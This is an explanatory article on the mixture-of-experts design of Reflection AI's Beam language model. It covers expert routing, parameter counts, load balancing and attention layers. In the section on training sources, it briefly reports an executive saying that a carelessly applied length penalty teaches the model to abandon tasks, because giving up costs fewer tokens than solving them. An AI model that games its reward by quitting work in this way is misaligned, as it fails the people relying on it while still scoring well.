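# Architecture and training of Reflection AI's Beam model

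## What Beam is and the terms needed to read about it

Beam is a large language model that Reflection AI, a New York company, released in October 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set during training, which are together called its weights. It handles only text, and Reflection built it for coding, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Models read and write text in units called tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them to process any one token. It also reports that Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens before the later stages of training, and that Beam can take up to one million tokens into account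 at once. Beam uses so few of its parameters per token because it has a mixture-of-experts design, in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

### Reflection AI and the road to October 2026

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection in March 2024 (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Laskin is chief executive. Antonoglou, who worked on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, is president and chief technology officer. The company spent its first year building coding agents out of public view, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion. Nvidia supplied about $800 million of that, according to a summary in Particle News. Reflection also set itself a larger goal, saying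 it would train a frontier model on tens of trillions of tokens and publish the weights. Laskin presented the company as an American answer to Chinese open-weight developers such as DeepSeek. On its website, Reflection says it believes the way to more capable models is reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at scale.

The model took longer than the company first hoped. FutureSearch mentions targets in early 2026 that slipped. From February onwards management promised a release "later this year", and Antonoglou repeated this in July. Access to computing power probably contributed to the delay. In June, Reflection signed a $6.3 billion deal for access to Nvidia GB300 chips at a SpaceX data centre, and the hardware came online that month. *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Reflection trained Beam on these machines.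 If so, the main training runs must have taken place between June and early October. That is consistent with the company's account that pretraining took under four weeks and reinforcement learning another four, with a middle stage of unstated length between them.

That is faster than FutureSearch expected. In August, its median forecast for Beam's release was 25 January 2027, with an 80% interval from mid-October 2026 to October 2027, partly because it reasoned that no one completes a frontier pretraining run and all the work that follows in a single quarter.

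Reflection unveiled Beam on 5 October 2026. Only a select group could try an early version, through a waitlist, while the company finished its evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Reflection released the weights on 16 October on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. FutureSearch treats this release, Beam 1.0, as the long-awaited flagship, though it also cites a report in The Information that Reflection planned a larger version for early 2027.

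### One token's path through the model

Beam is a transformer, like nearly all current large language models. Given a sequence of tokens, a transformer computes a probability for every token that might come next. A language model does everything else, from answering a question to repairing a program, by repeating this computation.

Software called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's reference catalogue of model designs, lists Beam's vocabulary size as 151,936 entries. The model uses each token's number to look up its embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. If "as" is one token in a line of Python code that begins "import numpy as", it has the same embedding there as it would in a novel, because the model has not yet used any information from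 the neighbouring tokens.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 52 of them in Beam, and each layer does two things to it.

The first is attention, the operation by which a token draws information from earlier tokens. The layer multiplies the vector of each token by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update "as", it compares the query of "as" with the key of every token up to and including "as" itself. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In the standard form, for a token at position i,

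output(i) = Σ a(i,j) · v(j), summed over all j ≤ i,

where a(i,j) is the softmax of q(i)·k(j)/√d, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. If there were only two tokens to look at, with scores of 2 and 0, they would receive weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The layer adds the output to the vector it started from, so that "as" now carries some trace of the fact that "numpy" stood before it. In practice a layer runs many such comparisons side by side, each with matrices of its own.

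Beam has 43 local attention layers, which attend only to the last 512 tokens, and 9 global attention layers, which attend to the whole context. In both kinds, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software running the model stores them instead of recomputing them. This store is called the KV cache, and it can take up a lot of memory for long texts.

The feed-forward network comes after attention and works on each token's vector separately. It typically multiplies the vector into a wider one, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result back to the original width. The layer then adds this result to the running vector. In a dense layer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called the router scores them and picks a few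 for each token. Raschka explains that a large total number of parameters lets a model take up more knowledge in training, while the compute needed to run it depends mainly on the few experts in use. Beam has three dense layers followed by 49 mixture-of-experts layers.

After the last layer, the model scores the vector for "as" against each of the 151,936 vocabulary entries and applies softmax again to turn the scores into a probability for every possible next token. A well-trained model should put most of the probability on "np", programmers' usual abbreviation for numpy. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the new token through the model in the same way. A reply of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10,000 passes through the model, or somewhat fewer with certain shortcuts. Reflection emphasizes the number of tokens Beam needs to finish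 a task because, at a given cost per pass, a shorter answer costs less.

### The stages of training

Training starts from parameters that are essentially random, and Beam's ran in three stages.

Pretraining is the first stage and uses the most text. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of writing and code. The text already contains the right answer, so each prediction can be scored. The usual score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a score of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives only 0.11. The training software adjusts the parameters a little at a time to lower the average score. The model learns grammar and facts about programming libraries without explicit instruction, because they help with prediction. Reflection calls the resulting model Beam Base.

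Mid-training continues the process on data chosen for specific goals. Deutscher reports that Beam's mid-training aimed to improve the model's reasoning and increase its context length, which is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training adjusts it according to a reward for the result. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Many of the tasks involve running code or commands, which the model does inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where mistakes do no damage. The aim is to turn a good predictor of text into a model that gets tasks done. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection also penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens, so that it would learn to work concisely. This stage used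 the most hardware, 10,500 GPUs (the processors that do the bulk of the computation) compared with 6,144 for pretraining. Writers often use "post-training" for whatever comes after the model has learned to predict text, which in Beam's case is mostly reinforcement learning.

### Where the facts about Beam come from

The reliability of a figure about Beam depends a good deal on whether it describes the finished model or how Reflection made it.

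Anyone can check the finished model's architecture. Developers normally publish weights with a configuration file, a short list of settings that software needs to build the network before loading the parameters. An Oakland University lecture goes through these settings for another mixture-of-experts model: 36 layers, 128 experts in each, 4 experts per token, a vocabulary of 201,088 and a local attention window of 128 tokens. Developers have little room to misstate such numbers, because wrong ones would stop the weights from loading or make the model produce nonsense. Adding up the sizes of the arrays in the download gives the total number of parameters, and the active number can be calculated from the same sizes and the number of experts per token. *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* (Raschka, 2026) describes updating the catalogue as technical reports and configurations come out. The catalogue's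 entry for Beam lists 501.3 billion total parameters and 23.4 billion active ones, and EconoTimes' *Reflection AI Makes Beam Weights Available for Download to Developers* (2026) gives the same numbers.

Almost every figure about Beam's training comes from two posts by Reflection, "Introducing Beam" of 5 October and "Beam is available" of 16 October, including the 23.8 trillion tokens, the numbers of GPUs, the weeks each stage took and the number of rollouts. Outsiders can't confirm these figures from the weights. They are plausible, and Reflection would run some risk in inventing them, but they are the company's account of its own work. Press reports differ slightly on the reinforcement learning run. Deutscher gives 10,000 GPUs, which looks rounded, while Constantin and Marshall both give 10,500.

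Reflection's benchmark scores also come from its own posts, but the weights are public, so others can rerun the tests. Outside firms such as Artificial Analysis, which measures and ranks models, have begun to do so.

The best source so far for the reasons behind the design is Antonoglou's interview with Marshall. Antonoglou said that if a team applies the length penalty carelessly, the model learns not to solve the task at all, because giving up takes fewer tokens than working. This account is useful and plausible. He also said of the shorter answers, "You don't give up anything." That performance claim deserves more caution because it comes from an executive with a product to promote, and only a comparison of Beam trained with and without the penalty could really settle it.

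A technical report might have supplied that comparison, along with much else about the data and methods. Reflection promised one for October, but there is no sign that it appeared that month. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) lists code for customising the model and tools for measuring the effects among the items released with the weights on 16 October, but it does not list a technical report. The timeline that FutureSearch compiled after the release does not include one either.

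### Beam's basic figures

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Text-only transformer with mixture-of-experts layers | Released model, via Raschka |
| Total parameters | 501.3 billion | Released model, via Raschka |
| Active parameters per token | 23.4 billion (4.7% of the total) | Released model, via Raschka |
| Layers | 52: 3 dense, 49 with experts | Released model, via Raschka |
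| Experts | 256 in each expert layer, 8 used per token | Released model, via Raschka |
| Attention | 43 local layers (512 tokens), 9 global layers | Released model, via Raschka |
| Vocabulary | 151,936 tokens | Released model, via Raschka |
| Context length | 1,048,576 tokens | Released model, via Raschka |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence | Released model, via Raschka |
| Pretraining data | 23.8 trillion tokens | Reflection's post, via Constantin |
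| Pretraining run | Under four weeks on 6,144 GB300 GPUs | Reflection's post, via Constantin |
| Reinforcement learning run | Four weeks on 10,500 GB300 GPUs, more than 100 million rollouts | Reflection's post, via Constantin |
| Preview and release of weights | 5 October and 16 October 2026 | Public record, via FutureSearch |

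## How 501 billion parameters become 23 billion per token

Beam stores 21 times as many parameters as it uses on any one token because most of the parameters in its expert layers are inactive. Each of the 49 expert layers uses only 8 of its 256 experts for a given token. The attention layers and the three dense layers run in full for every token.

### How an expert layer handles one token

By the time a token's vector reaches the experts, attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens. Call this vector u. The router holds one learned vector, e(i), for each of the 256 experts. It takes the dot product of u with every one of them and turns the results into scores. The layer keeps the eight experts with the highest scores and runs u through each of the eight separately. It multiplies each output by a weight that depends on the expert's score, adds up the results, and adds the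 total to the running vector:

output = u + Σ g(i) · FFN_i(u), summed over the 8 chosen experts.

Here FFN_i is the feed-forward network of expert i, and the weights g(i) normally sum to one.

Raschka's catalogue entry for Beam does not specify how the router computes its scores, but the usual method is well documented elsewhere. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, set it out for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model from the American company Arcee AI that also has 256 routed experts per layer. In Trinity Large,

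s(i) = σ(u · e(i)) and g(i) = s(i) / Σ s(j), summed over the chosen experts j,

where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a layer had only four experts and kept two, and the dot products came out at 2, 1, 0 and −1. The scores would be 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. The layer would keep the first two experts and give them weights of 0.55 and 0.45. It would never compute the outputs of the other two, and that is the whole saving.

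Some models use softmax here instead of the sigmoid. With softmax, raising one expert's score lowers all the others, whereas the sigmoid scores each expert independently. Sirovatka and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it kept the router's raw scores more stable. Recent models from Tencent and Poolside also use sigmoid routing, according to Raschka. It would be a natural choice for Beam, though other choices would fit the same parameter count.

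Every expert layer has its own router, which picks 8 of that layer's 256 experts for each token. A token passing through Beam therefore uses 392 of the model's 12,544 experts. Each layer allows about 410 trillion combinations of 8 experts, so two tokens can easily share some experts and differ in the rest. The word "expert" can mislead, because any division of labour comes from training and need not match a subject that a person would recognise, such as law or Python.

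Beam also rescales the vector before each attention or feed-forward step and rescales the result before adding it back, which is called sandwich normalisation. Raschka's entry also lists depth-scaled residuals, which shrink each layer's contribution according to the number of layers. Trinity Large does something similar. It has 60 layers, so the multiplier on each outgoing vector starts at 1/√60, or about 0.13. The same rule would give about 0.14 for Beam's 52 layers. Without some such control, the contributions of dozens of layers could outweigh the original vector early in training.

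Beam's first three layers are dense, so they have no router. Arcee also made the first six layers of Trinity Large dense, with the stated aim of stabilising the early representations. That makes sense because a vector that has passed through only a layer or two still carries little context for a router to use.

### Counting the parameters

The two published totals are enough to work out how big Beam's experts are. Let E be the number of parameters in one expert from each of the 49 expert layers, taken together, and let N be everything outside the experts. Then

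N + 256E = 501.3 billion
N + 8E = 23.4 billion.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 248E = 477.9 billion, so E is about 1.93 billion. Dividing by 49 gives about 39.3 million parameters per expert. N, which covers the embeddings, the attention layers, the three dense layers and the routers, is about 8.0 billion.

The experts hold about 493 billion parameters, or 98% of the model, but supply only 15.4 billion of the 23.4 billion that run on each token. Every token uses the same remaining third or so, which is why Beam activates 3.1% of its routed experts but 4.7% of its parameters.

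People often confuse these two percentages. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, or 3.3%, and 4 of its 256 routed experts, or 1.56%. A VentureBeat article on a later version of the model mixed them up, giving the active share as "1.56%, or 13 billion parameters". The article also attributed the sparsity to Trinity's attention mechanism, but the sparsity comes from the feed-forward layers.

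Trinity Large can be used to check the arithmetic because Sirovatka and colleagues published its full dimensions. Its experts use SwiGLU, a common feed-forward network with three weight matrices. Two map the vector from the layer's width to the expert's internal width, and the third maps it back. Both widths are 3,072, so one expert has 3 × 3,072 × 3,072 parameters, or 28.3 million. There are 54 expert layers with 256 routed experts each, so the routed experts have 391.4 billion parameters. The attention layers, embeddings, dense layers and shared experts (experts that process every token) add about 7.2 billion. This gives about 399 billion parameters in total and 13.3 billion active per token, close to the published 400 billion and 13 billion.

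For Beam, the calculation has to run in reverse, from the parameter count to the dimensions. If its experts also have three matrices, the layer width multiplied by the expert width must be about 13.1 million. A layer width of 5,120 with an expert width of 2,560 would fit almost exactly, as would 4,096 with 3,200. These pairs are only candidates, because the totals alone aren't enough to choose between them.

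The estimate for the size of a single expert is more reliable, because rounding in the two totals has little effect after division by 248. A larger uncertainty is whether the active count includes the embeddings. Some developers leave them out, as Raschka notes for one of the models compared below. If Beam's figure left out 1.5 billion embedding parameters, a single expert would have 39.2 million parameters instead of 39.3 million, and N would rise from 8.0 billion to about 9.5 billion.

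### What sparsity saves, and what it doesn't

As a rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 FLOP (floating-point operations) per active parameter for each token it generates. This is because almost all of a model's parameters sit in matrices that multiply a vector. The hardware multiplies each parameter by one entry of the vector and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter.

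Beam needs about 47 billion FLOP per token, or 2 for each of its 23.4 billion active parameters. A dense model with 501.3 billion parameters would need about a trillion.

The rule is approximate, but it should be close for short contexts. It leaves out the computation needed to compare a token with all the earlier ones, which depends more on the length of the context than on the number of parameters. It also slightly overstates the computation for the input embeddings if the active count includes them, since the model looks up one row of the embedding table instead of multiplying by the whole table. At a layer width of around 5,000, that table would hold about 0.8 billion parameters, or 3% of Beam's active total.

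Marshall reports that Reflection also estimates the compute per token from a model's active parameters. On that basis, he calculated that Muse Spark Open, the 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released a day before Beam's weights came out, uses about 1.8 times as much compute per token as Beam (42 billion active parameters divided by 23.4 billion). This ratio measures only arithmetic, and a provider's actual costs also depend on memory, networking and how efficiently the software uses the chips.

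All 501 billion parameters must be kept in memory, even though each token uses only 23 billion. The router in each layer chooses experts only when a token's vector arrives, and the next token may need a different set of eight. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 501 gigabytes, before counting the KV cache.

In principle, a server could keep most experts in slower, cheaper storage and fetch them when needed. This can work for a single user who can tolerate delays, but it works badly for a busy service, which processes tokens from many users together. If routing were even and independent across tokens, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 64% of the experts in each layer, and a batch of 100 would use about 96%, so the server would end up fetching nearly all of them.

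Developers usually spread the experts over several GPUs and send each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its experts. Arcee trained Trinity Large this way, using groups of eight GPUs in which each GPU held 32 of a layer's 256 experts. If too many tokens are routed to experts on the same GPU, the other seven finish early and have to wait for it.

### How routing fails and how developers keep it even

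Nothing in the basic routing method prevents tokens from piling up on a few experts, and training tends to make the imbalance worse. The experts and the router start out random, so a few experts receive somewhat more tokens than the others by chance. Only the chosen experts take part in a prediction, so only they improve from it. As they improve, the router learns to give them higher scores, and they receive still more tokens. An expert that receives no tokens stays close to its random starting point. VentureBeat describes the result as a few "winners" among untrained "dead weight". In the worst case, a model with Beam's layout would hold 256 experts per layer in memory but use the same eight for every token.

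One remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that the developer adds to the prediction error during training. Sirovatka and colleagues use this form:

L = α · Σ f(i) · P(i), summed over all experts.

f(i) is the number of tokens that expert i receives divided by its fair share, so a value of 1 means an even load. P(i) is the average fraction of the total router score that goes to expert i, and α is a small constant. A perfectly even load gives L = α. If Beam sent every token to the same eight of its 256 experts, f would be 256/8 = 32 for each of them, and L could reach 32α. Training can't adjust f directly, because f is a count and doesn't vary smoothly with the parameters, so it adjusts P instead, lowering the scores of the overloaded experts.

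This penalty changes the goal of training. Some tokens may be best handled by a popular expert, but a strong penalty pushes them elsewhere even if the prediction gets worse. A weak penalty may fail to balance the load. Developers therefore looked for a way to balance the load without changing the prediction objective.

Bias adjustment does this by giving each expert an extra number, b(i), which the layer adds to the score when it picks the top experts. The weights g(i) still depend on the original scores alone. After each training step, the software counts the tokens that each expert received, n(i), compares them with the average, n̄, and updates the bias:

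b(i) ← b(i) + γ · sign(n̄ − n(i)).

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and γ is a small fixed step. In a layer with Beam's layout, a batch of one million tokens gives an average load of 31,250 tokens per expert. The update lowers the bias of an expert with 60,000 tokens by the same γ as that of an expert with 31,251, making each slightly less likely to be among the top eight next time.

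Arcee used this rule, with a small correction that keeps the average bias at zero, for Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, two smaller models with 128 routed experts per layer. Routing was then unstable in the early runs of Trinity Large, and Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that the fixed step was the cause. If each expert has an ideal bias, the rule can't settle on it, because every update moves the bias up or down by the full γ. The biases therefore oscillate, and the combined size of these movements across a layer grows with the number of experts.

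Their replacement is called SMEBU, short for Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates. It makes the size of each correction depend on the size of the imbalance:

v(i) = (n̄ − n(i)) / n̄
Δb(i) = λ · tanh(κ · v(i)).

The tanh function is nearly a straight line for small inputs and levels off at −1 and +1 for large ones. Arcee set λ to 0.0005 and κ to 2. An expert with twice the average load has v = −1, and its correction is −0.00048, almost the maximum. An expert that is 1% over the average gets a correction of −0.00001, about fifty times smaller. The method then subtracts the average correction from each one and combines the result, in equal parts, with a running average of earlier corrections. This last step is the momentum in the method's name, and it is meant to cancel out random variation between batches.

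Arcee's engineers also tried corrections that grew in proportion to the imbalance, with no upper limit. These evened out the load quickly at first but led to instability later in training, so the engineers kept the clamp. They also kept a version of the auxiliary loss, applied within each sequence, to supplement the bias rule. A batch can be balanced overall while each document in it relies on only a few experts, and the bias rule doesn't detect that.

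Trinity Large finished training on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike. This is good evidence that SMEBU can work at this scale, but weaker evidence that it was necessary. The team describes SMEBU as one of its methods for stabilising the run, so other changes may have contributed, and Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini also finished without spikes using the older rule. Sirovatka and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation about oscillation is a hypothesis. The mathematics is convincing, since a fixed step can't converge, but oscillation might still be harmless in many models.

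Reflection has written mostly about Beam's reinforcement learning and has not publicly said which balancing method it used. The released weights could provide a partial answer. A bias for each expert would appear in them as a list of 256 numbers per expert layer, whereas an auxiliary loss is used only during training and adds no parameters. Balance also matters in reinforcement learning, where small differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it can send the same token to different experts.

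### How Beam's layout compares

Arcee, Reflection, Meta and Marin each divided their experts differently. Marin is an open research project that released a 535-billion-parameter base model in November 2026. The figures for Trinity Large in this table come from Sirovatka and colleagues, and the rest come from Raschka. The sizes of a single routed expert in Beam, Muse Spark Open and Marin's model are estimates based on the subtraction used earlier.

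| | Beam | Trinity Large | Muse Spark Open | Marin 535B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 501.3 billion | 400 billion | 816 billion | 535.5 billion |
| Active parameters | 23.4 billion (4.7%) | 13 billion (3.3%) | 42 billion (5.1%) | 22.8 billion, without embeddings (4.3%) |
| Layers | 52, of which 3 dense | 60, of which 6 dense | 62, all with experts | 48 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 of 256 | 4 of 256 | 8 of 256 | 8 of 384 |
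| Shared experts | None | 1 | None | 2 |
| Parameters per routed expert | About 39 million | 28 million | About 50 million | About 28 million |

Adding experts while keeping the number used per token fixed gives a model more capacity with almost no extra compute, but it also requires more memory, makes balancing harder, and leaves each expert with less data. With perfectly even routing, each of Beam's experts would have processed about 740 billion of the 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens. Trinity Large is sparser and was trained on less text, so each of its experts would have processed about 270 billion. Sirovatka and colleagues accepted this because they wanted as much capacity as possible with a low active count.

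Beam's sparsity is ordinary for late 2026. Raschka's catalogue includes a 600-billion-parameter model from StepFun with 27 billion active parameters (4.5%) and a 428-billion-parameter one from MiniMax with 23 billion (5.4%). But the range among large models is wide. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is only slightly larger than Beam, at 550 billion parameters, but it uses 55 billion of them per token. By the 2-FLOP rule, it requires more than twice as much computation per token as Beam. A 594-billion-parameter model from November 2026 uses only 17 billion. So many developers have ended up near 5% that it seems a reasonable choice, but this isn't strong evidence that 5% is the best one, because these companies read each other's reports and copy what works.

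For a given number of active parameters, a developer can use many small experts or a few large ones. Small experts allow more combinations. Choosing 4 from 256, as Trinity Large does, gives about 175 million possible sets per layer, compared with 410 trillion for Beam. But GPUs process small matrices less efficiently, and sending each token to more experts moves more data between chips. Arcee increased the internal width of its experts as its models grew, from a quarter of the layer width in Trinity Nano to half in Trinity Mini and the full layer width in Trinity Large. Sirovatka and colleagues give throughput, rather than model quality, as the reason for the last increase.

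Meta and Marin use a latent mixture of experts, in which a matrix compresses each token's vector before it goes to the experts and the layer expands the result afterwards. Muse Spark Open compresses the vector from 8,192 numbers to 4,096, and Marin's model compresses it from 6,144 to 3,072. At a given internal width, halving the vector halves the parameters in each expert and the data that travels between GPUs, but the compression may lose some information. Raschka's entry for Beam lists no such step. Marin's model has total and active parameter counts close to Beam's, but it has 50% more routed experts, each about 30% smaller, plus two shared ones.

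A shared expert skips the router and processes every token. It is meant to handle processing that all text needs, such as basic grammar, which many of the routed experts would otherwise each have to learn. A shared expert can also save time. In Instella-MoE, a small model in Raschka's catalogue, the next layer begins its attention step as soon as the shared experts' output is ready, while the model is still combining the routed experts' results.

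Beam has no shared expert, and neither do Muse Spark Open or the MiMo-V2.5 models, the larger of which has over a trillion parameters. Most of the other recent large models in the catalogue have one or two. Without a shared expert, the router can choose all eight experts for each token. It can still learn to send most tokens to a generalist expert if that helps, although the balancing methods work against this. Adding a shared expert of the same size to each of Beam's 49 expert layers would increase the total parameter count by only 0.4%, but it would raise the active count from 23.4 to 25.3 billion, and with it the computation per token by about 8%. Reflection could have avoided that increase by routing each token to seven experts instead of eight, but the router would then have had less freedom in matching experts to tokens.

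## How Beam's attention layers work and what they cost in memory

Unlike Beam's expert layers, whose work per token stays the same, its attention layers can need more computation and memory as the text gets longer. This is because they compare each new token with earlier ones and keep the earlier tokens' keys and values in memory. Beam limits this growth mainly by letting only 9 of its 52 layers use the whole context.

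### Heads, and how they share keys and values

An attention layer runs several query-key comparisons in parallel, called heads. Each head scores earlier tokens by q(i) · k(j)/√d, and softmax turns a score s into the weight exp(s) / Σ exp(s), where the sum runs over all the positions the layer covers. The layer then joins the outputs of all the heads into one vector, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the token's running vector. Separate heads let a token draw on several earlier tokens for different reasons. In code, one head might link a closing bracket to its opening bracket while another links a variable to the line that set its value.

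The division by √d dates from the 2017 paper by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google that introduced the transformer. If the entries of two random vectors have a typical size of 1, their dot product has a typical size of √d, or 11.3 for vectors of 128 numbers. Without the division, softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one token from the start, leaving gradients too small for the model to learn much.

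In the original design, every head has its own keys and values, all of which are stored in the KV cache. In 2019, Noam Shazeer proposed that all heads share a single set, which makes the cache much smaller but can reduce quality somewhat. Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google proposed grouped-query attention as a compromise in 2023. In their method, a few query heads share one set of keys and values, and they found that quality stayed close to that of the original design. Grouped-query attention is now the usual choice, and 96 of the 138 models counted in Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* use it or a close relative.

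Beam is one of them. Raschka puts its cache at 208 KiB per token, which is 4 KiB for each of the 52 layers (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). At two bytes per number, 4 KiB holds 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values, so each layer most likely has eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each. A dense 33-billion-parameter coding model in the same catalogue has 52 layers, eight key-value heads and the same cache size per token.

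The catalogue doesn't give the number of query heads, but the parameter counts narrow it down. About 8.0 billion of Beam's parameters lie outside the experts. Suppose the layer width is 5,120, one of the candidates from the earlier calculation, and each query head needs a query matrix, an output matrix and an equally large matrix for the output gate described below. Then 48 heads fit well:

| Part of the model | Parameters |
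|---|---|
| Query, output and gate matrices for 48 heads in 52 layers | 4.91 billion |
| Key and value matrices | 0.55 billion |
| Input and output embeddings | 1.56 billion |
| Routers | 0.06 billion |
| Three dense feed-forward networks, each the size of eight experts | 0.94 billion |
| Total outside the experts | 8.02 billion |

Adding the experts gives 501.27 billion parameters in total and 23.43 billion active, which match the published 501.3 and 23.4. A layer width of 4,096 with 64 heads gives slightly low figures for both. Other combinations might also match, so 48 query heads is an estimate, but a fairly good one. It would mean that six query heads share each set of keys and values. Without sharing, Beam would store 24 KiB per layer for every token instead of 4 KiB.

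### Local and global layers

A local layer in Beam uses the attention formula but sums over only the last 512 tokens. Iz Beltagy and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used this kind of sliding window in 2020 to process long documents, and Google's Gemma models helped make the mix of local and global layers common. Raschka counts 46 models with some version of it.

Suppose a program sets a timeout of 30 seconds on line 12 and uses it on line 900. At line 900, a local layer can't attend directly to line 12, which is probably thousands of tokens back, but a global layer can. Local layers can also pass information along in steps, because the vector of a token 500 positions back already contains some information from the 500 positions before it. Five local layers in a row can carry information across about 2,500 tokens, but each step mixes it with other information, so exact details such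 as the number 30 may be lost.

Reflection may have placed a global layer at every sixth position in Beam, since 43 local and 9 global layers fit that pattern as long as the first global layer is among the first four layers. Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, has the same spacing, repeating a block of five local layers and one global layer eight times for a total of 40 local and 8 global layers. If Beam's first global layer is the fourth, the three dense layers are all local, and the first expert layer and the model's last layer are both global. Raschka's entry gives only the counts, so the order could also be irregular.

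Replacing most global layers with local ones seems to do little harm to ordinary next-token prediction. When Google's team tested different mixtures for Gemma 3 in 2025, even seven local layers for each global one barely changed the prediction error. However, prediction error is not very sensitive to the loss of global layers, since most words depend mainly on the text just before them. Finding one line in a large code base depends far more on the global layers, and Beam has only nine.

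### Normalised queries and keys, and a gate on the output

During training, the queries and keys can grow until the scores are very large. Softmax then gives almost all the weight to one token, the gradients nearly vanish, and training may become unstable. In 2020, Alex Henry and colleagues proposed preventing this by normalising the queries and keys before comparing them. Google researchers later used a version of this method to keep the training of a 22-billion-parameter vision model stable.

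The current form, usually called QK-Norm, divides each query and key by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Raschka, in *Chapter 4 Concept Guides*, describes it as a stabiliser for large models. Without the learned scales, every normalised vector of 128 numbers has length √128, so the dot product of two such vectors is at most 128. After the division by √d, the score is at most about 11.3, however large the original vectors were.

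Another drawback of softmax is that its weights must add up to one, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Many models learn to put the unwanted weight on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. A local layer can't do this after 512 tokens, because the first token is no longer in its window.

Beam's output gate gives a head a way to contribute almost nothing. The layer computes

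gated output(i) = σ(W_G · x(i)) × output(i),

where x(i) is the token's vector, W_G is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid and the multiplication works entry by entry. If the sigmoid returns 0.02, only 2% of that entry gets through. Zihan Qiu and colleagues, most of them in Alibaba's Qwen team, compared about 30 variants of gated attention in 2025 and found that a gate in this position improved models most consistently. It also largely removed the attention sinks. Other developers have taken a different route to the same end: Recursive's 40-billion-parameter coding model has learned sinks, which give the unwanted weight somewhere harmless to go.

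The gates add about 1.6 billion parameters, or 7% of the active total, if Beam's gate has one value for each entry of the output, as the count above assumes. A gate with a single value per head would need far fewer.

### Position in local and global layers

A language model must distinguish "a − b" from "b − a", but the attention formula doesn't account for word order. If a layer attends to the same tokens in a different order, their keys and values stay the same, and so does the sum.

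Beam's local layers use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. The layer splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle p · θ, where p is the token's position and each pair has its own θ. After rotation, the dot product of a query at position i and a key at position j depends on their positions only through i − j. The layer can therefore learn a pattern such as "the token three places back" and apply it anywhere in the text. In the original version, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle, so different pairs capture short and long distances.

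RoPE becomes a problem when a text is longer than any the model was trained on, because the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions then reach angles that didn't occur in training. This can't happen in a local layer, where the distance between query and key never exceeds the window.

The global layers have no position encoding (NoPE). This can work because each token has access only to itself and earlier tokens, which provides some information about order. A token at position 10 averages over 10 tokens and one at position 1,000 averages over 1,000, and a network can learn to use the difference. Adi Haviv and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models trained without position encodings still learn about position. In 2023 Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, on small reasoning tasks, such models coped better than others with inputs longer than those in training. Beam's local layers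 also help, because if one comes first, the vectors already contain some information about the order of neighbouring tokens when they reach a global layer.

The combination has become popular. Raschka's catalogue lists it for Muse Spark Open, Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, Recursive's coding model and two smaller models from Aleph Alpha and Domyn, all from October and November 2026. The combination lets developers lengthen the context without adjusting any rotations, but it probably makes the model worse at tracking how far apart tokens are. If a program sets the timeout twice, the two assignments have very similar keys in a global layer, so the model has to rely on indirect evidence of which came later.

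### Why Beam scales its queries

A longer context also dilutes attention. Take the highest score that plain QK-Norm allows, 11.3, and suppose that one token gets it while all the others get 0. The relevant token then receives a weight of

exp(11.3) / (exp(11.3) + n − 1)

in a context of n tokens. That is 89% at 10,000 tokens, 45% at 100,000 and under 8% at a million. The irrelevant tokens score no better than before, but there are so many of them that together they drown out the one that matters.

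To keep the weight steady, exp(s) has to grow in proportion to n, so the score has to grow with the logarithm of n. Multiplying the query by a slowly rising factor does this. Meta used such a rule in the global layers of Llama 4 in 2025:

factor(p) = 1 + 0.1 · ln(⌊(p + 1)/8192⌋ + 1),

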